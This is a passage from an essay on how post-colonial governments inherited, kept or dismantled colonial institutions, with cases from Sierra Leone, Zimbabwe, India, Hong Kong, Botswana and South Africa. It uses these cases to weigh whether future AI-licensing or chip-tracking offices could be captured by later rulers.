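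Acemoglu, Chaves and colleagues (2014), in *Indirect Rule and State Weakness in Africa*, point out that Mamdani never explained why governments made different choices. Their main case is Sierra Leone, where Britain set up indirect rule in 1896. A paramount chief held office for life, and only members of recognised ruling families could stand. Chiefs and their relatives dominated the party that governed at independence in 1961, so naturally it kept the system. Siaka Stevens is a better test because he was a trade unionist with no chiefly connections and came to power by defeating the chiefs' party. He still kept the system, removing chiefs he disliked and relying on the others to deliver votes. In 1972 he strengthened the chiefs by abolishing the elected councils that Britain had added in the 1940s. One chief later told the researchers how he influenced elections: "if I say left they go left".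 A 2009 law preserved the institution as it had stood at the end of colonial rule.

Other rulers abolished or weakened traditional authorities. Sékou Touré abolished chieftaincy in Guinea. In Ghana, Nkrumah's government took away the chiefs' courts and cut off their money, and in 1957 and 1958 it removed or replaced hundreds of them. In Uganda, Milton Obote sent the army to attack the palace of the king of Buganda in 1966, and the next year he removed the kingdom's autonomy from the constitution.

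Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to how powerful the chiefs were. Sierra Leone had no large kingdom before colonial rule, so no single chief could threaten the president. The kings of Asante in Ghana and of Buganda in Uganda had their own followers, whom no new ruler could hope to direct. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on three countries whose histories Acemoglu and colleagues already knew. Nkrumah's record in Ghana offers some further support, because he kept the cocoa board and broke the chiefs' power in the same years. The board had no supporters who would follow it against him, while the chiefs of Asante joined the farmers in an opposition party.

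So new rulers seem more likely to keep institutions they can command. But getting rid of the chiefs left Nkrumah and Obote more dependent on their armies, which overthrew them.

### Emergency and sedition laws

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony in which a white minority had governed itself since 1923. In 1960 its parliament passed the Law and Order (Maintenance) Act, which let the government ban meetings and publications and restrict its opponents' movements. The chief justice of the federation to which the colony belonged resigned in protest. In November 1965, days before declaring independence without Britain's consent, the white government proclaimed a state of emergency that allowed detention without trial, and it kept this in force throughout the guerrilla war that followed. *State Formation and State Consolidation in Post Colonial Southern Africa* (Lodge, 1996) reports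 that state spending grew by thirty percent a year between 1969 and 1978, and that by 1980 more than a third of it was military.

Mugabe, who had spent about ten years in Rhodesian prisons, took office in April 1980 and kept both the act and the emergency. He had some reason to, since the country contained two rival guerrilla armies as well as the old white one, and South Africa was organising sabotage. But his government soon used the powers against ZAPU, the other main liberation party. In 1982 it arrested Dumiso Dabengwa and Lookout Masuku, who had commanded ZAPU's forces during the war. When a court acquitted them the following year, the government immediately detained them again under the emergency powers and held them until 1986.

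The history of one immunity law shows how little repeal can achieve. In 1975 the white government protected ministers and soldiers from prosecution for acts done in good faith against terrorism. In 1980 a court acquitted Edgar Tekere, one of Mugabe's ministers, of killing a white farmer under that law. Mugabe's government repealed the law, but by 1982 it had used its emergency powers to give its security forces a similar immunity.

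Parliament kept renewing the emergency until July 1990. It had lasted more than fourteen years before Mugabe took power and just over ten under him. The 1960 act stayed in force until 2002, when Mugabe's party was facing its first serious electoral challenge. The Supreme Court had struck down the act's permit rule for processions in 1994, but the law that replaced the act still gave the police wide control over public gatherings.

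India kept its colonial sedition law after independence. In 1870 Britain had added a section to the Indian penal code that made it a crime to excite "disaffection" towards the government, and it later used the section to imprison Gandhi. After independence, the authorities used it to prosecute Tara Singh, a Sikh opposition leader. Nehru told parliament in 1951 that the sooner India got rid of the section the better, but it stayed in the penal code. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld it but limited it to words that incite violence or tend to cause public disorder.

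Judges followed the limit more closely than the police did. In the early 2010s police brought sedition cases against a cartoonist and against thousands of villagers protesting against a nuclear power station. Few sedition cases ended in conviction, but defendants could spend months in jail or years in court first. In May 2022 the Supreme Court told governments to stop using the section while it was under review. A new criminal code replaced it in July 2024, after independent India had kept it for 77 years, as long as Britain had. The new code doesn't mention sedition, but it punishes words that endanger India's "sovereignty, unity and integrity". It also raises the maximum prison term that can be given instead of a life sentence from three years to seven.

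Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997 without becoming independent, but its new government kept the colonial sedition law. The colonial government had last used it during the riots of 1967, against newspapers that supported Beijing. Days before the handover, the legislature passed an amendment that would have required prosecutors to prove an intention to cause violence, but no government brought it into force. The authorities did not use the original law again until September 2020, when police arrested Tam Tak-chi, a radio host and opposition politician, over slogans and speeches. In 2022 a court sentenced five speech therapists to 19 months in prison for publishing children's books in which wolves attacked a village of sheep. In 2024 a new security law replaced the colonial provision and raised the maximum sentence for a first offence from two years to seven.

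A government can leave a power unused without having decided against using it. For most of those 23 years, a reasonable observer could have called the Hong Kong law a dead letter, but keeping it took no effort and nobody in government had much reason to spend time repealing it.

### Rhodesia's intelligence service

Rhodesia set up its Central Intelligence Organisation in 1963 under Ken Flower, a Cornish-born policeman. It reported on African nationalists at home, gathered intelligence abroad, and helped create RENAMO, a rebel force that attacked Mozambique, whose government was sheltering Mugabe's guerrillas. No statute established the organisation. It was part of the prime minister's office, so whoever became prime minister controlled it.

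When Mugabe became prime minister, he asked Flower to stay. In his memoir, *Serving Secretly* (1987), Flower recalled that when he told Mugabe about the service's attempts to kill him, Mugabe laughed them off. Keeping Flower made sense because Mugabe had just won an election and did not yet control the army. Flower knew which white officers might attempt a coup and what the South Africans were doing, and nobody in Mugabe's party could have learned this quickly.

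Much of the rest never reached the new government. Around the time of the 1980 election, Rhodesian officers burned many of their papers or took them to South Africa. RENAMO also went to South Africa, where military intelligence expanded it into a far more destructive force. Some of the officers who stayed were secretly working for South Africa. In this case, the old service's enemies, now in government, and its former ally, South Africa, each inherited part of it.

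Flower retired in 1981, after little more than a year under Mugabe, and former guerrillas filled more and more of the service under the new minister for security, Emmerson Mnangagwa. The service committed its worst abuses for Mugabe after Flower left. Between 1983 and 1987 the government fought a campaign in Matabeleland, ZAPU's stronghold, in which its troops killed thousands of civilians. *Breaking the Silence* (1997), a report by church investigators, documents that intelligence officers detained and tortured people there. The service still exists, and Mnangagwa became president in 2017.

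### Which powers passed on most easily

The power to withhold payment was probably the easiest to inherit. A marketing board needed a legal monopoly, some clerks and a bank account, but no one's political loyalty, so it worked for Nkrumah's party as it had for the governor. The power to permit was almost as easy to inherit on paper, since Kenya's licensing rule remained law, but its effect depended on the officials who enforced it. Branch and Cheeseman think Kenya's government may have controlled the countryside more tightly than the towns. They contrast it with Tanzania and Zambia, which never built such an extensive network of officials, and note that the administration was much weaker in Kenya's north.

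Surveillance was the hardest power to pass on. An informer network depends on personal trust, and a file is useful only if it survives and someone can interpret it. Mugabe inherited an experienced chief and an organisation, but he had to rebuild much of the staff before he could rely on the organisation. This comparison rests on a single intelligence service handed over after a bitter war, so a friendlier handover might well have gone more smoothly.

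| Institution | Time from handover to use against the new government's opponents | What mainly carried it over |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's Provincial Administration | Under 3 years | Staff and statute |
| Rhodesia's emergency powers | About 2 years | Statute |
| India's sedition law | About 3 years | Statute |
| Hong Kong's sedition law | 23 years | Statute |
| Rhodesia's intelligence service | About 2 years | Staff, at first |

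Ghana's cocoa board is not in the table because its political use began before independence. In the other cases, laws remained useful to the new rulers for longer than staff or files did. Hong Kong's law still worked after half a century without a prosecution, when hardly anyone who had enforced it could still have been in post. Staff were valuable for the first few years, after which the new rulers could train or appoint their own. Files seem to have mattered least, though perhaps only because the Rhodesians destroyed so many.

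New rulers were sometimes required to keep the staff they inherited. Namibia's 1990 independence settlement obliged the government to keep existing civil servants on their old pay and benefits. Since it could not dismiss them, the new government hired its own people alongside them. Lodge records that the bureaucracy grew from 43,000 people to more than 70,000 in four years, partly to make room for returning exiles.

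## How much the colonial inheritance explains

Kenya's government used a British licensing law to stop opposition rallies. The law made this easier, but that doesn't prove it caused the repression, because a government with a secure majority could have passed a similar law itself.

Accounts of colonial legacies often fail to separate three claims: that colonial institutions persisted after independence, that they persisted because of how the colonial powers designed them, and that this design caused the later abuse. A list of institutions that survived independence can support the first claim. The second requires comparing institutions that were designed differently. The third also requires knowing what happened in places that lacked the institution.

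### The colonial state as a model and as a prize

The political scientist Crawford Young made a classic case that colonial ways of governing survived independence in *The African Colonial State in Comparative Perspective* (1994). People called the independent countries new states, he wrote, but "in reality they were successors to the colonial regime". Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson quote the line in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), a well-known study of why some former colonies are much richer than others. Young thought the new rulers inherited routines and assumptions about how to govern, as well as offices and laws. On this view, colonial habits could survive even if every colonial office was abolished, because the new leaders had learned what government was by watching colonial officials. This makes the theory hard to test, since a despotic government seems to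 confirm it whether or not it kept any colonial institutions.

The historian Frederick Cooper put more weight on incentives. He called the colonial state a "gatekeeper" because it had few means of reaching into African society but controlled the point where the colony met the outside world. In his account, as summarised in *The colonial and postcolonial state*, a review of how historians have written about decolonisation, independent governments took over the gate without the outside force that had protected it. Because controlling the gate was almost the only route to wealth or power, rulers used patronage and coercion to keep control of it.

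If Cooper is right, he supplies the motive missing from the four premises about AI controls. He also implies that the danger is smaller where politicians can make a good living after losing office, because they have less reason to misuse the state's powers to stay in.

### Settler mortality and the wealth of former colonies

Acemoglu and colleagues tried to measure the long-run effect of colonial institutions. In their theory, the state in some colonies, such as the Belgian Congo, existed mainly to extract resources, while in others, such as Australia, European settlers demanded secure property and limits on government. Fewer settlers went where disease was likely to kill them, so those places were more likely to get an extractive state. Both kinds of institution persisted after independence.

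Rich countries can afford better institutions, so a simple comparison between countries can't establish that good institutions make them rich. The study therefore uses an instrument, a variable that is related to a country's institutions and affects its income only through them. The instrument is the death rate among Europeans in each colony between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. Local adults had largely acquired immunity to these diseases, so Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the diseases themselves are unlikely to explain today's poverty.

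The calculation first uses the death rates to predict how well each of 64 former colonies protected investors from expropriation in 1985–95, on a scale from 0 to 10. Death rates alone account for 27 percent of the variation. It then relates income to the part of the score that death rates predict. One extra point multiplies income per person by about two and a half (a rise of 0.94 in its logarithm, with a standard error of 0.16). On this estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

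Albouy (2012), in a comment with the same title, disputed the death rates. For 36 of the 64 countries, the figures came from other countries. In 1878 a yellow fever epidemic killed 49 percent of a French force in western Mali in two months, and the study multiplied this by six to get an annual rate of 2,940 deaths per thousand. The rate can exceed a thousand because the measure assumes that a new soldier replaces each one who dies. The study took the rate for countries as distant as Angola and Uganda from another campaign in western Mali. It also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter, and it used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor.

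Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed death rates and adjusted for whether the remaining rates came from military campaigns or African labourers. The link between death rates and institutions shrank by about two-fifths, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. With such a weak link, estimates of how institutions affect income are unreliable, and the range of plausible effects was often infinite.

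Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60 percent of their sample and that his result depended heavily on one country, Gambia. They capped every death rate at 250 per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century expert had considered the maximum for the unhealthiest places. The link then held up even in Albouy's sample of 28 countries. The cap is reasonable, because most people who refuse a one-in-four chance of dying in their first year would also refuse a one-in-two chance. But Albouy had already pointed out that it removes much of the variation within Africa. The finding deserves only moderate confidence because it depends on how a few extreme values are treated.

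Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about capture by a successor. It concerns a broad score for the security of property, not any particular police force or licensing office. The study's measure of early institutions is even coarser, because it gives every territory that was a colony in 1900 the lowest possible score and so does not distinguish Ghana from Kenya. In Australia and Canada, the settlers and their descendants kept running the institutions they had built, so persistence there shows little about what happens when the controller changes.

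In some of the study's historical examples, governments copied an old practice rather than inheriting a working institution. Guatemala and El Salvador reintroduced forced labour to grow coffee, and Mobutu reinstated it in Zaire. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that bad institutions last because new elites can avoid the cost of building better ones, and because the smaller the elite, the more each member gains from extraction. In both cases the design of the institution would cause it to persist, but the study's regressions don't test either explanation.

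### Britain as an heir

Colonial governments also inherited institutions from earlier rulers. In *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism*, Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2022) examine what Britain did with the local institutions it found. They gathered data on 463 local treasuries in eleven African territories around 1950, mainly from surveys by Lord Hailey, a retired colonial governor. They compared the data with anthropologists' and historians' accounts of how the same areas had governed themselves before colonial rule.

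Only 17 percent of the local authorities consisted of a chief alone, while 35 percent combined a chief with a council and 48 percent were councils with no chief. If Mamdani was right that Britain turned chiefs into despots, lone chiefs should have dominated local government. The form of local authority closely followed precolonial government. A chief governed alone in 89 percent of the areas where the precolonial ruler had faced no effective council, but in only 15 percent of those where a council had restrained the ruler and 11 percent of those with no precolonial state.

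Britain kept the local institutions it found largely because it had little money and few officials. It did invent powerful chiefs in eastern Nigeria, but the experiment failed. Local people considered the new chiefs illegitimate, and the chiefs were bad at raising taxes. After the Women's War, a revolt in 1929, Britain replaced them with clan councils.

Chiefs had picked the largest group of members on only 12 percent of the councils, and British officials on 3 percent, which suggests that most councils were not powerless. Areas under a lone chief spent about 39 percent of their budgets on administration, including the salaries of chiefs and officials, compared with 18 percent in areas with councils. The areas with councils did not consistently spend more on schools, clinics and roads, so it is unclear who benefited from the saving. They may also have differed from the other areas in ways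 that the study did not measure. Still, the study is useful evidence that the design of an institution affects how the people who run it behave.

The study supports the premise that new controllers usually keep what they inherit, because Britain did so across much of a continent, but it weakens the claim that colonial design made local government despotic. Bolt and colleagues still think that colonial rule contributed to dictatorship at the national level. They conjecture that traditions that restrained a village chief could not restrain a president who had an army and a central treasury and ruled a country that outsiders had assembled from many societies. Data from around 1950 cannot test this conjecture.

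### What independent governments built for themselves

If independent governments had simply kept what they inherited, their tax systems should have stayed much the same. Dharmapala and Suesse test this in *Decolonization and Fiscal Capacity* (2024), using tax records from 42 African countries between 1900 and 1972. They count only taxes that are hard to collect, such as income tax, and leave out customs duties and marketing board revenue. Because GDP figures for the colonial period are unreliable, they measure revenue per person in days of an urban worker's wages.

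Countries became independent in different years, so the study lines them up by year of independence. It compares each group with Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, which Portugal ruled until the mid-1970s. Before independence, revenue followed similar trends in each group and the Portuguese colonies. About five years after independence, it began to pull ahead in the independent countries. After ten years the gain was between six and seven days' wages per person, which was large compared with revenue of about eight days' wages in the year before independence.

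The three Portuguese colonies are an awkward comparison group because Portugal was fighting wars in all of them for much of the 1960s. But Dharmapala and Suesse found a similar result when they compared countries that became independent before 1960 with countries that did so later. Colonies with many European settlers, which already taxed heavily, showed no clear gain. Alexander Lee and Jack Paine (2019) had earlier found no detectable change in revenue growth after decolonisation, though Dharmapala and Suesse say their own data account better for changes in prices and wages.

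They think that tax revenue rose because people were more willing to pay a government they saw as their own. There is little direct evidence for this because opinion polls from the 1960s are rare. Whatever the reason, many new rulers ended up with a stronger tax system than the one they had inherited, and if they misused that extra power, the colonial inheritance can't be the only cause. Most independent governments also stopped using forced labour, which colonial governments had been phasing out. The delay of about five years is also informative, because Dharmapala and Suesse note that policy and personnel stayed much the same in the first years of independence.

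The colonial imprint may have continued to fade. Foa (2017), in *Persistence or Reversal of Fortune?*, argues that since decolonisation the global pattern of strong and weak states has increasingly been reverting to what it was before colonial rule.

### Governments that abolished the chiefs

The historian David Fieldhouse thought explanations of African underdevelopment should put far more weight "on the policies adopted by the new rulers of Africa" and on the political systems that supported them. He denied that the inherited dependence on commodity exports had doomed African economies. He based this view on his reading of the historical record rather than on a statistical test. Countries that got rid of an inherited institution offer a rough check on his view, because their rulers then governed without it.

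Sékou Touré's government abolished Guinea's chiefs at the end of 1957, while the country was still under French rule. The next year Guinea rejected France's terms for a continuing association, and France cut off aid and withdrew its administrators and doctors, so Touré's government probably inherited less than almost any other in Africa. His party set up village committees that took over much of the chiefs' work, and it became the only legal party. His government imprisoned thousands of real and imagined opponents, many of whom died in Camp Boiro, a prison camp in the capital.

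Tanganyika, which became part of Tanzania in 1964, removed its chiefs from local government in 1963. Julius Nyerere's government had already replaced the colonial provincial and district commissioners with political appointees, although it kept many former colonial civil servants for some time. Elections continued, but only candidates the ruling party approved could stand. In the 1970s officials moved millions of rural people into planned villages, often by force. Yet Tanzania had no civil war or successful coup, and Nyerere gave up the presidency voluntarily in 1985.

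Sierra Leone kept its chiefs and fared no better than either country. It became a one-party state in 1978, and civil war broke out in 1991. In their study of indirect rule, Acemoglu and colleagues cite the view that the war was a reaction by alienated young people against the chiefs' system.

Governments therefore abused their power both with inherited chiefs and without them. This supports Fieldhouse to the extent that chieftaincy was not necessary for abuse, but chieftaincy may still have made some abuses worse. The best evidence for that comes from Sierra Leone. In 2014 Acemoglu, Tristan Reed and Robinson reported that chiefdoms with fewer ruling families, where chiefs faced less competition, had lower levels of education and child health. Differences between national governments cannot explain the result, because all these chiefdoms are in the same country. It is good evidence that a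 detail of an institution's design can do harm long after the founders have left.

Guinea and Tanzania are also evidence that abolishing an institution may not fully protect people from it. Chiefs had served the government, but they could also obstruct it. Once they were gone, the ruling party could deal with the villages directly.

### Survivors are easier to notice

Institutions that new rulers closed early leave fewer records, so a count based on known cases can badly overstate how many survived. Suppose new rulers inherited 100 institutions and kept 40. If historians notice 80 percent of the survivors but only 20 percent of the rest, they will know of 32 that survived and 12 that were closed, and may conclude that the rulers kept nearly three-quarters of what they inherited.

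The search for abuse also biases the choice of cases. People looking for the roots of dictatorship study police forces and detention laws, but rarely the land survey or the weather service, which new governments also inherited and mostly went on using for the same purposes. Kenya's Provincial Administration and the sedition laws of India and Hong Kong are famous because governments used them against their opponents, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments use inherited institutions this way.

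Bolt and colleagues make a related criticism of several influential books on colonial Africa, including Young's and Mamdani's. Young, Mamdani and the others chose their cases at their own discretion, so it is unclear how typical those cases were. Bolt and colleagues avoided this problem by trying to cover every local treasury in the territories they studied. Following the same 463 treasuries from 1950 to 1975 and counting the closures would give a real survival rate.

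Even a complete list would not show what caused what, because rulers did not choose at random which institutions to keep. Ghana and Uganda, whose governments broke the chiefs' power, already differed from Sierra Leone before independence because they had powerful kingdoms. Comparing the three countries' later histories therefore mixes the effect of breaking the chiefs' power with the effect of having had a powerful kingdom.

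### Limits of the colonial analogy

It is reasonable to use this record to understand how capture happens, but not to estimate how often. Kenya shows that a new government can turn an inherited permit rule against its opponents within three years. Cooper gives a reason to expect trouble when one office controls access to something valuable and its holders have too much to lose by giving it up. The budgets of the local treasuries suggest that it matters whether one person or a council holds the power. We can't use any of this to estimate how likely a later government is to capture an office that licenses AI models.

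Colonial rulers designed many of their institutions to control people who could not vote them out. In a democracy, a legislature that sets up AI licensing answers to voters, and the courts and newspapers that might object to misuse already exist. Many new states had to establish such checks while taking over the police. Independence was also a one-time transfer of power, and the movements that won it often expected to stay in office, whereas parties in an established democracy know they will eventually lose it. The colonial record therefore probably overstates the danger in a country with strong courts and regular changes of government. It is a better guide to a country whose ruling party already controls the judges.

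But some differences make AI controls easier to abuse. A marketing board dealt with huge numbers of farmers, who could grow less or smuggle their crop over a border. An office that licensed the most advanced AI models would deal with a handful of companies and would need far fewer staff to control them. Those companies, though, can afford to sue, lobby and move some of their work abroad, which cocoa farmers could not, so it is hard to say whether the small numbers would help the office or the companies more.

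Guinea's experience gives some reason to doubt that leaving a control unbuilt will stop a ruler who wants one. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a party can organise village committees within months, while a system for tracking chips needs specialised hardware and the cooperation of the few companies that make it.

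## Institutions that resisted their next controller

Kenya's regional assemblies lasted about a year, and no government ever brought Hong Kong's amendment to its sedition law into force. Both cases fit the fourth premise, that safeguards do not reliably prevent reuse. But brand-new assemblies and an amendment that never took effect are weak safeguards, and some better-established ones have held. It is hard to tell why, because a ruler who fails to capture an institution often also faces a strong opposition, a free press and rivals in his own party, any of which might have stopped him even without the safeguard.

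### Botswana's assemblies

Accountability may be hardest to remove where it is older than the state. Among the Tswana, the main people of Botswana, a chief discussed most public business and heard court cases in the kgotla, an assembly of the adult men. Formally, the assembly only gave advice. But McGill International Review's *How Botswana Shaped Its Own Destiny and Became a Model of Development* quotes the anthropologist Isaac Schapera, who found that assemblies overruled the chief fairly often and that people were seldom afraid to speak frankly.

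At independence in 1966, Botswana had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. Over the next three decades, its economy grew faster than any other in the world. *An African Success Story* partly credits the kgotla. A ruler who had to answer to an assembly could take less for himself. This made power less worth fighting over and other groups more willing to let the state grow strong. Britain mostly left the assemblies alone because it wanted the territory as a route to the interior. When it tried to assert its authority over the chiefs in the 1930s, two of them sued. They lost, but the chiefs' united opposition and then the Second World War blocked the policy.

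Simpler explanations account for much of Botswana's record. Its government set up a meat board with the same kind of monopoly as Ghana's cocoa board, but the board paid ranchers well. As many as two-thirds of the members of the early parliaments owned medium or large herds, so underpaying ranchers would have cut their own income. Diamond revenue later gave every faction a reason not to upset the arrangement. The first president, Seretse Khama, also made some unusual choices, such as transferring mineral rights from the tribes to the nation in 1967, although the main diamond deposits lay under his own people's land and he probably knew it.

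Lesotho is the best comparison with Botswana because it had the same kind of assemblies and, as Lodge notes, both countries kept their precolonial borders. But wars with the Boers concentrated power in a single paramount chief, and in 1910 Britain created a council that he and the other chiefs dominated. The kgotla lost much of its influence. When the prime minister, Chief Leabua Jonathan, lost the 1970 election, he seized power.

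That comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of countries, and *An African Success Story* presents its explanation as a conjecture that statistics cannot test. Tucker (2013), in *Rock the Kgotla?*, complained that only about one paragraph in the paper's 53 pages discusses how the assemblies constrained anyone. Some scholars think the modern kgotla just approves what the government has already decided.

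The kgotla, Botswana's public assembly, has stopped the government at least once. In January 1991 residents of Maun used one to denounce a plan to dredge a river in the Okavango Delta, and the government suspended the project. The San, a minority with little standing in Tswana politics, had no such success when the government moved them out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve from 1997 onwards, though the High Court ruled in their favour in 2006. One party governed for 58 years, from independence until it lost the 2024 election, so in that time the assemblies never had to restrain a rival party that had taken over the state.

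### Appointment and removal in South Africa

South Africa is a better test because one president tried to control several institutions with different protections at roughly the same time. Jacob Zuma, who held office from 2009 to 2018, was a new controller from the same party as his predecessors. The State Capture Commission (2022), a judicial inquiry under Raymond Zondo, examined how he and his allies tried to gain this control. Those allies included the Guptas, a family with large business interests.

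The tax service was captured most completely. In 2013 it had scored among the world's top five revenue authorities on a standard assessment. The president chose its head, and the commission found that Zuma promised the job to Tom Moyane while an official selection process was still under way. Moyane and the consulting firm Bain had already planned a restructuring, for which Bain then won a contract worth 167 million rand. Moyane forced out senior staff on the basis of a false story about an illegal "rogue unit", and broke up or restructured the teams that dealt with organised crime and tax evasion. He refused to discuss the changes with the finance minister and insisted on sending even his leave forms to the president. An earlier inquiry had concluded that all this was inevitable once Moyane arrived.

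Zuma's allies benefited mainly because the tax service no longer worked, whereas most accounts of capture describe a ruler who turns an institution against his enemies.

The Public Protector, an ombudsman who investigates official misconduct, had much stronger protection. The National Assembly chooses the holder by a 60 percent vote for a single seven-year term, and can remove them only on specified grounds and by a two-thirds vote. Thuli Madonsela took the post in 2009. In 2014 she reported that Zuma had improperly benefited from state spending on his private home, and two years later the Constitutional Court ordered him to repay part of the money. In her last report, on the Guptas, she required him to set up the inquiry that became the State Capture Commission, under a judge whom the chief justice would pick.

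The removal rule seems to have mattered more than the appointment rule. Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), held 264 of the Assembly's 400 seats until 2014 and 249 afterwards, enough to fill the post without other parties' votes. It could not have removed Madonsela on its own, because removal required a two-thirds majority, or 267 votes. If a simple majority had been enough, her job would have depended on Zuma's own MPs. Opposition parties needed 134 seats to block her removal, and after the 2009 election they had 136, so her protection depended on both the rule and the election result.

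The same rule then protected a much worse officeholder, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, who succeeded Madonsela in October 2016. In June 2017 she instructed parliament to begin changing the constitutional mandate of the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank. Marrian (2017), in *How spies and secrets set up Reserve Bank for attack*, saw this as part of a wider political campaign. In 2016, after banks had closed the Guptas' accounts, one of Zuma's ministers had proposed moving bank licensing from the Reserve Bank to the finance minister.

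The courts threw out Mkhwebane's instructions. The High Court found her report biased, according to Central Banking's *Sarb triumphs over public protector in latest ruling*. The Constitutional Court later upheld an order that she personally pay 15 percent of the bank's legal costs. According to Creamer Media's *Wrecking Ball*, the court found that she had acted dishonestly and in bad faith, and had produced no transcripts of her meetings with the president's office and the State Security Agency. In his dissent, the chief justice warned that such orders could make officials afraid to confront wrongdoing. The Assembly removed Mkhwebane only in September 2023, about a month before her term was due to end.

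The Reserve Bank survived, although the president appoints its governor too. Its mandate is in the constitution, which a simple majority cannot change. But its control of bank licences rested on an ordinary statute, which the ANC had enough votes to amend at any time. The bank kept that control for political rather than legal reasons, after the president's office disowned the minister's proposal.

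### Prosecutors and the Treasury

The prosecutors had strong protection on paper. Their national director served a single ten-year term so that no president could use reappointment to reward or punish them. Zuma got around this by paying the director, Mxolisi Nxasana, to leave. *Corruption Watch NPC and Others v President of the Republic* (2018), a ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, describes how Zuma set out to remove Nxasana within nine months of Nxasana's appointment. He first threatened an inquiry into Nxasana's fitness for office. His side then offered 10 million rand in a draft settlement, and later sent a draft that left the amount blank for Nxasana to fill in. Nxasana left in May 2015 with a settlement of 17.3 million rand, and Zuma appointed a replacement the next month.

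The court ruled the departure and the new appointment invalid and ordered Nxasana to repay the after-tax amount he had received. The old law had let a president suspend the director indefinitely without pay, and the court limited suspensions to six months on full pay. It also struck down a power to extend a director's term past retirement age, since a director hoping for an extension might try to please the president. But the ruling came in August 2018, six months after Zuma had left office, and only because campaign groups had sued. By then prosecutors had brought almost no cases against those involved. The commission found only one prosecution under the main anti-corruption law of 2004, and called this a "fundamental failure of a sovereign state function". It left the causes to a separate investigation.

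The Treasury's resistance is hard to credit to its design, because a president can dismiss a finance minister at will. In December 2015 Zuma replaced Nhlanhla Nene with Des van Rooyen, a little-known MP. Van Rooyen brought an adviser and a chief of staff he barely knew, and according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022), the two soon began sending confidential documents to the Guptas and their associates. The currency fell so sharply that Zuma removed van Rooyen after four days and brought back a former minister, Pravin Gordhan. Zondo called the Treasury's escape "almost a miracle". He credited Nene, Gordhan, officials who resisted, the press, campaigners, and the end of Zuma's party leadership in December 2017.

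| Institution | Who chooses its head | Main protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Protector | National Assembly, by 60 percent | Two-thirds vote for removal | Held until 2016, then a compliant successor |
| Reserve Bank | President | Mandate in the constitution | Held |
| Tax service | President | None that bound the president | Captured from 2014 |
| Prosecutors | President | Ten-year term | Captured through a payoff |
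| Treasury | President | None | Held, narrowly |

Formal protection is only a rough guide to which institutions resisted. The prosecutors had more of it than the Treasury, yet they gave way and the Treasury did not. The details of the protection are more useful because they show where each institution gave way. Zuma controlled who ran the tax service from the start, and he controlled the terms on which the director of prosecutions could leave. He had no equivalent way to remove Madonsela.

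Zuma may also have wanted to control some institutions more than others. Daily Maverick (2022) quotes Zondo's remark that the tax service was one of the few bodies that Zuma personally helped take over. The prosecutors mattered to him too, because they had dropped corruption charges against him in 2009 and could bring them back. The tax service was probably captured more fully than the Reserve Bank partly because he tried harder to capture it, not only because the two were designed differently. That explanation doesn't work as well for the Public Protector, whose investigation of him gave him a reason to want control of that office too.

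South Africa's Public Service Commission, which could only advise, was an even weaker safeguard under an earlier government. It was supposed to prevent favouritism in appointments, but Lodge records that governments habitually overruled its recommendations from the 1950s, soon after the National Party took power. The State Capture Commission recommended an open, competitive process for choosing the tax commissioner. It also warned that the special unit for recovering stolen public money still "depends upon the goodwill of the President", who decides what it may investigate.

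South Africa has been slower to fix well-known flaws in its law on prosecutors. An article in Daily Maverick argues that people had exploited these flaws for years and that the commission should have recommended systematic reform. A 2024 law created a permanent anti-corruption directorate, but the president still chooses both its head and the national director, according to BLSA's *Criminal justice*, a business group's reform tracker.

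### Courts, states and elections in India

When power is split between several holders, a new ruler has to win over or defeat each of them. India's constitution gives the courts, the states and an Election Commission powers of their own. In June 1975 a High Court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election over campaign offences. Thirteen days later her government declared an emergency that lasted 21 months, during which it detained about 110,000 people without trial.

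The other holders of power did not stop Indira Gandhi. Nine High Courts ruled that prisoners could still challenge their detention, but in April 1976 the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one. Gandhi had passed over three senior judges in 1973 to appoint a chief justice she preferred, and in 1977 she passed over H. R. Khanna, the lone dissenter in the detention case, for the same post. Her government dismissed the opposition government of Tamil Nadu. Parliament, where she had a large majority, postponed the election due in early 1976.

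An election ended the Emergency. Gandhi called it for March 1977, apparently because she expected to win, and lost her own seat. The Election Commission deserves great credit for running a vote that the government could lose, but it could not have forced her to hold one.

Indira Gandhi's successors included many people she had jailed. In 1978 they narrowed the emergency power so that "internal disturbance" no longer justified its use and no government could suspend the right to life. Their coalition was fragile and collapsed the following year, which fits the earlier argument that insecure successors protect inherited institutions from the next controller.

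They were less restrained with another power. The national government's right to take over a state comes from a British law of 1935, which let colonial governors take over provinces. Within weeks of winning, the new government used this right to dismiss nine state governments run by Gandhi's party. When she returned to office in 1980, she dismissed nine run by her opponents. The Supreme Court had allowed the 1977 dismissals, but in 1994 it ruled that courts could review them and that a vote in the state assembly should normally settle whether a government still had a majority. Dismissals became much rarer. Most national coalitions of that period also depended on regional parties, which had strong reasons to oppose such dismissals, so it is hard to say how much the ruling achieved alone.

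More recent disputes have concerned who appoints the people who hold these powers. In 1993 senior judges gave themselves the decisive say over new judges, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given politicians a share. This keeps governments out but leaves the judges answerable to nobody for their choices. The Election Commission has less protection. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice choose its members until parliament legislated. In December parliament replaced the chief justice on the panel with a minister chosen by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. The chief commissioner is still as hard to remove as a Supreme Court judge, but Mkhwebane's case suggests why that may not help much if the government picks the person.

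### A final court in another country

Many former British colonies kept the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court in London, as their highest court of appeal. Its judges don't depend on the local government for their appointments, pay or pensions, so a new ruler has no easy way to influence them.

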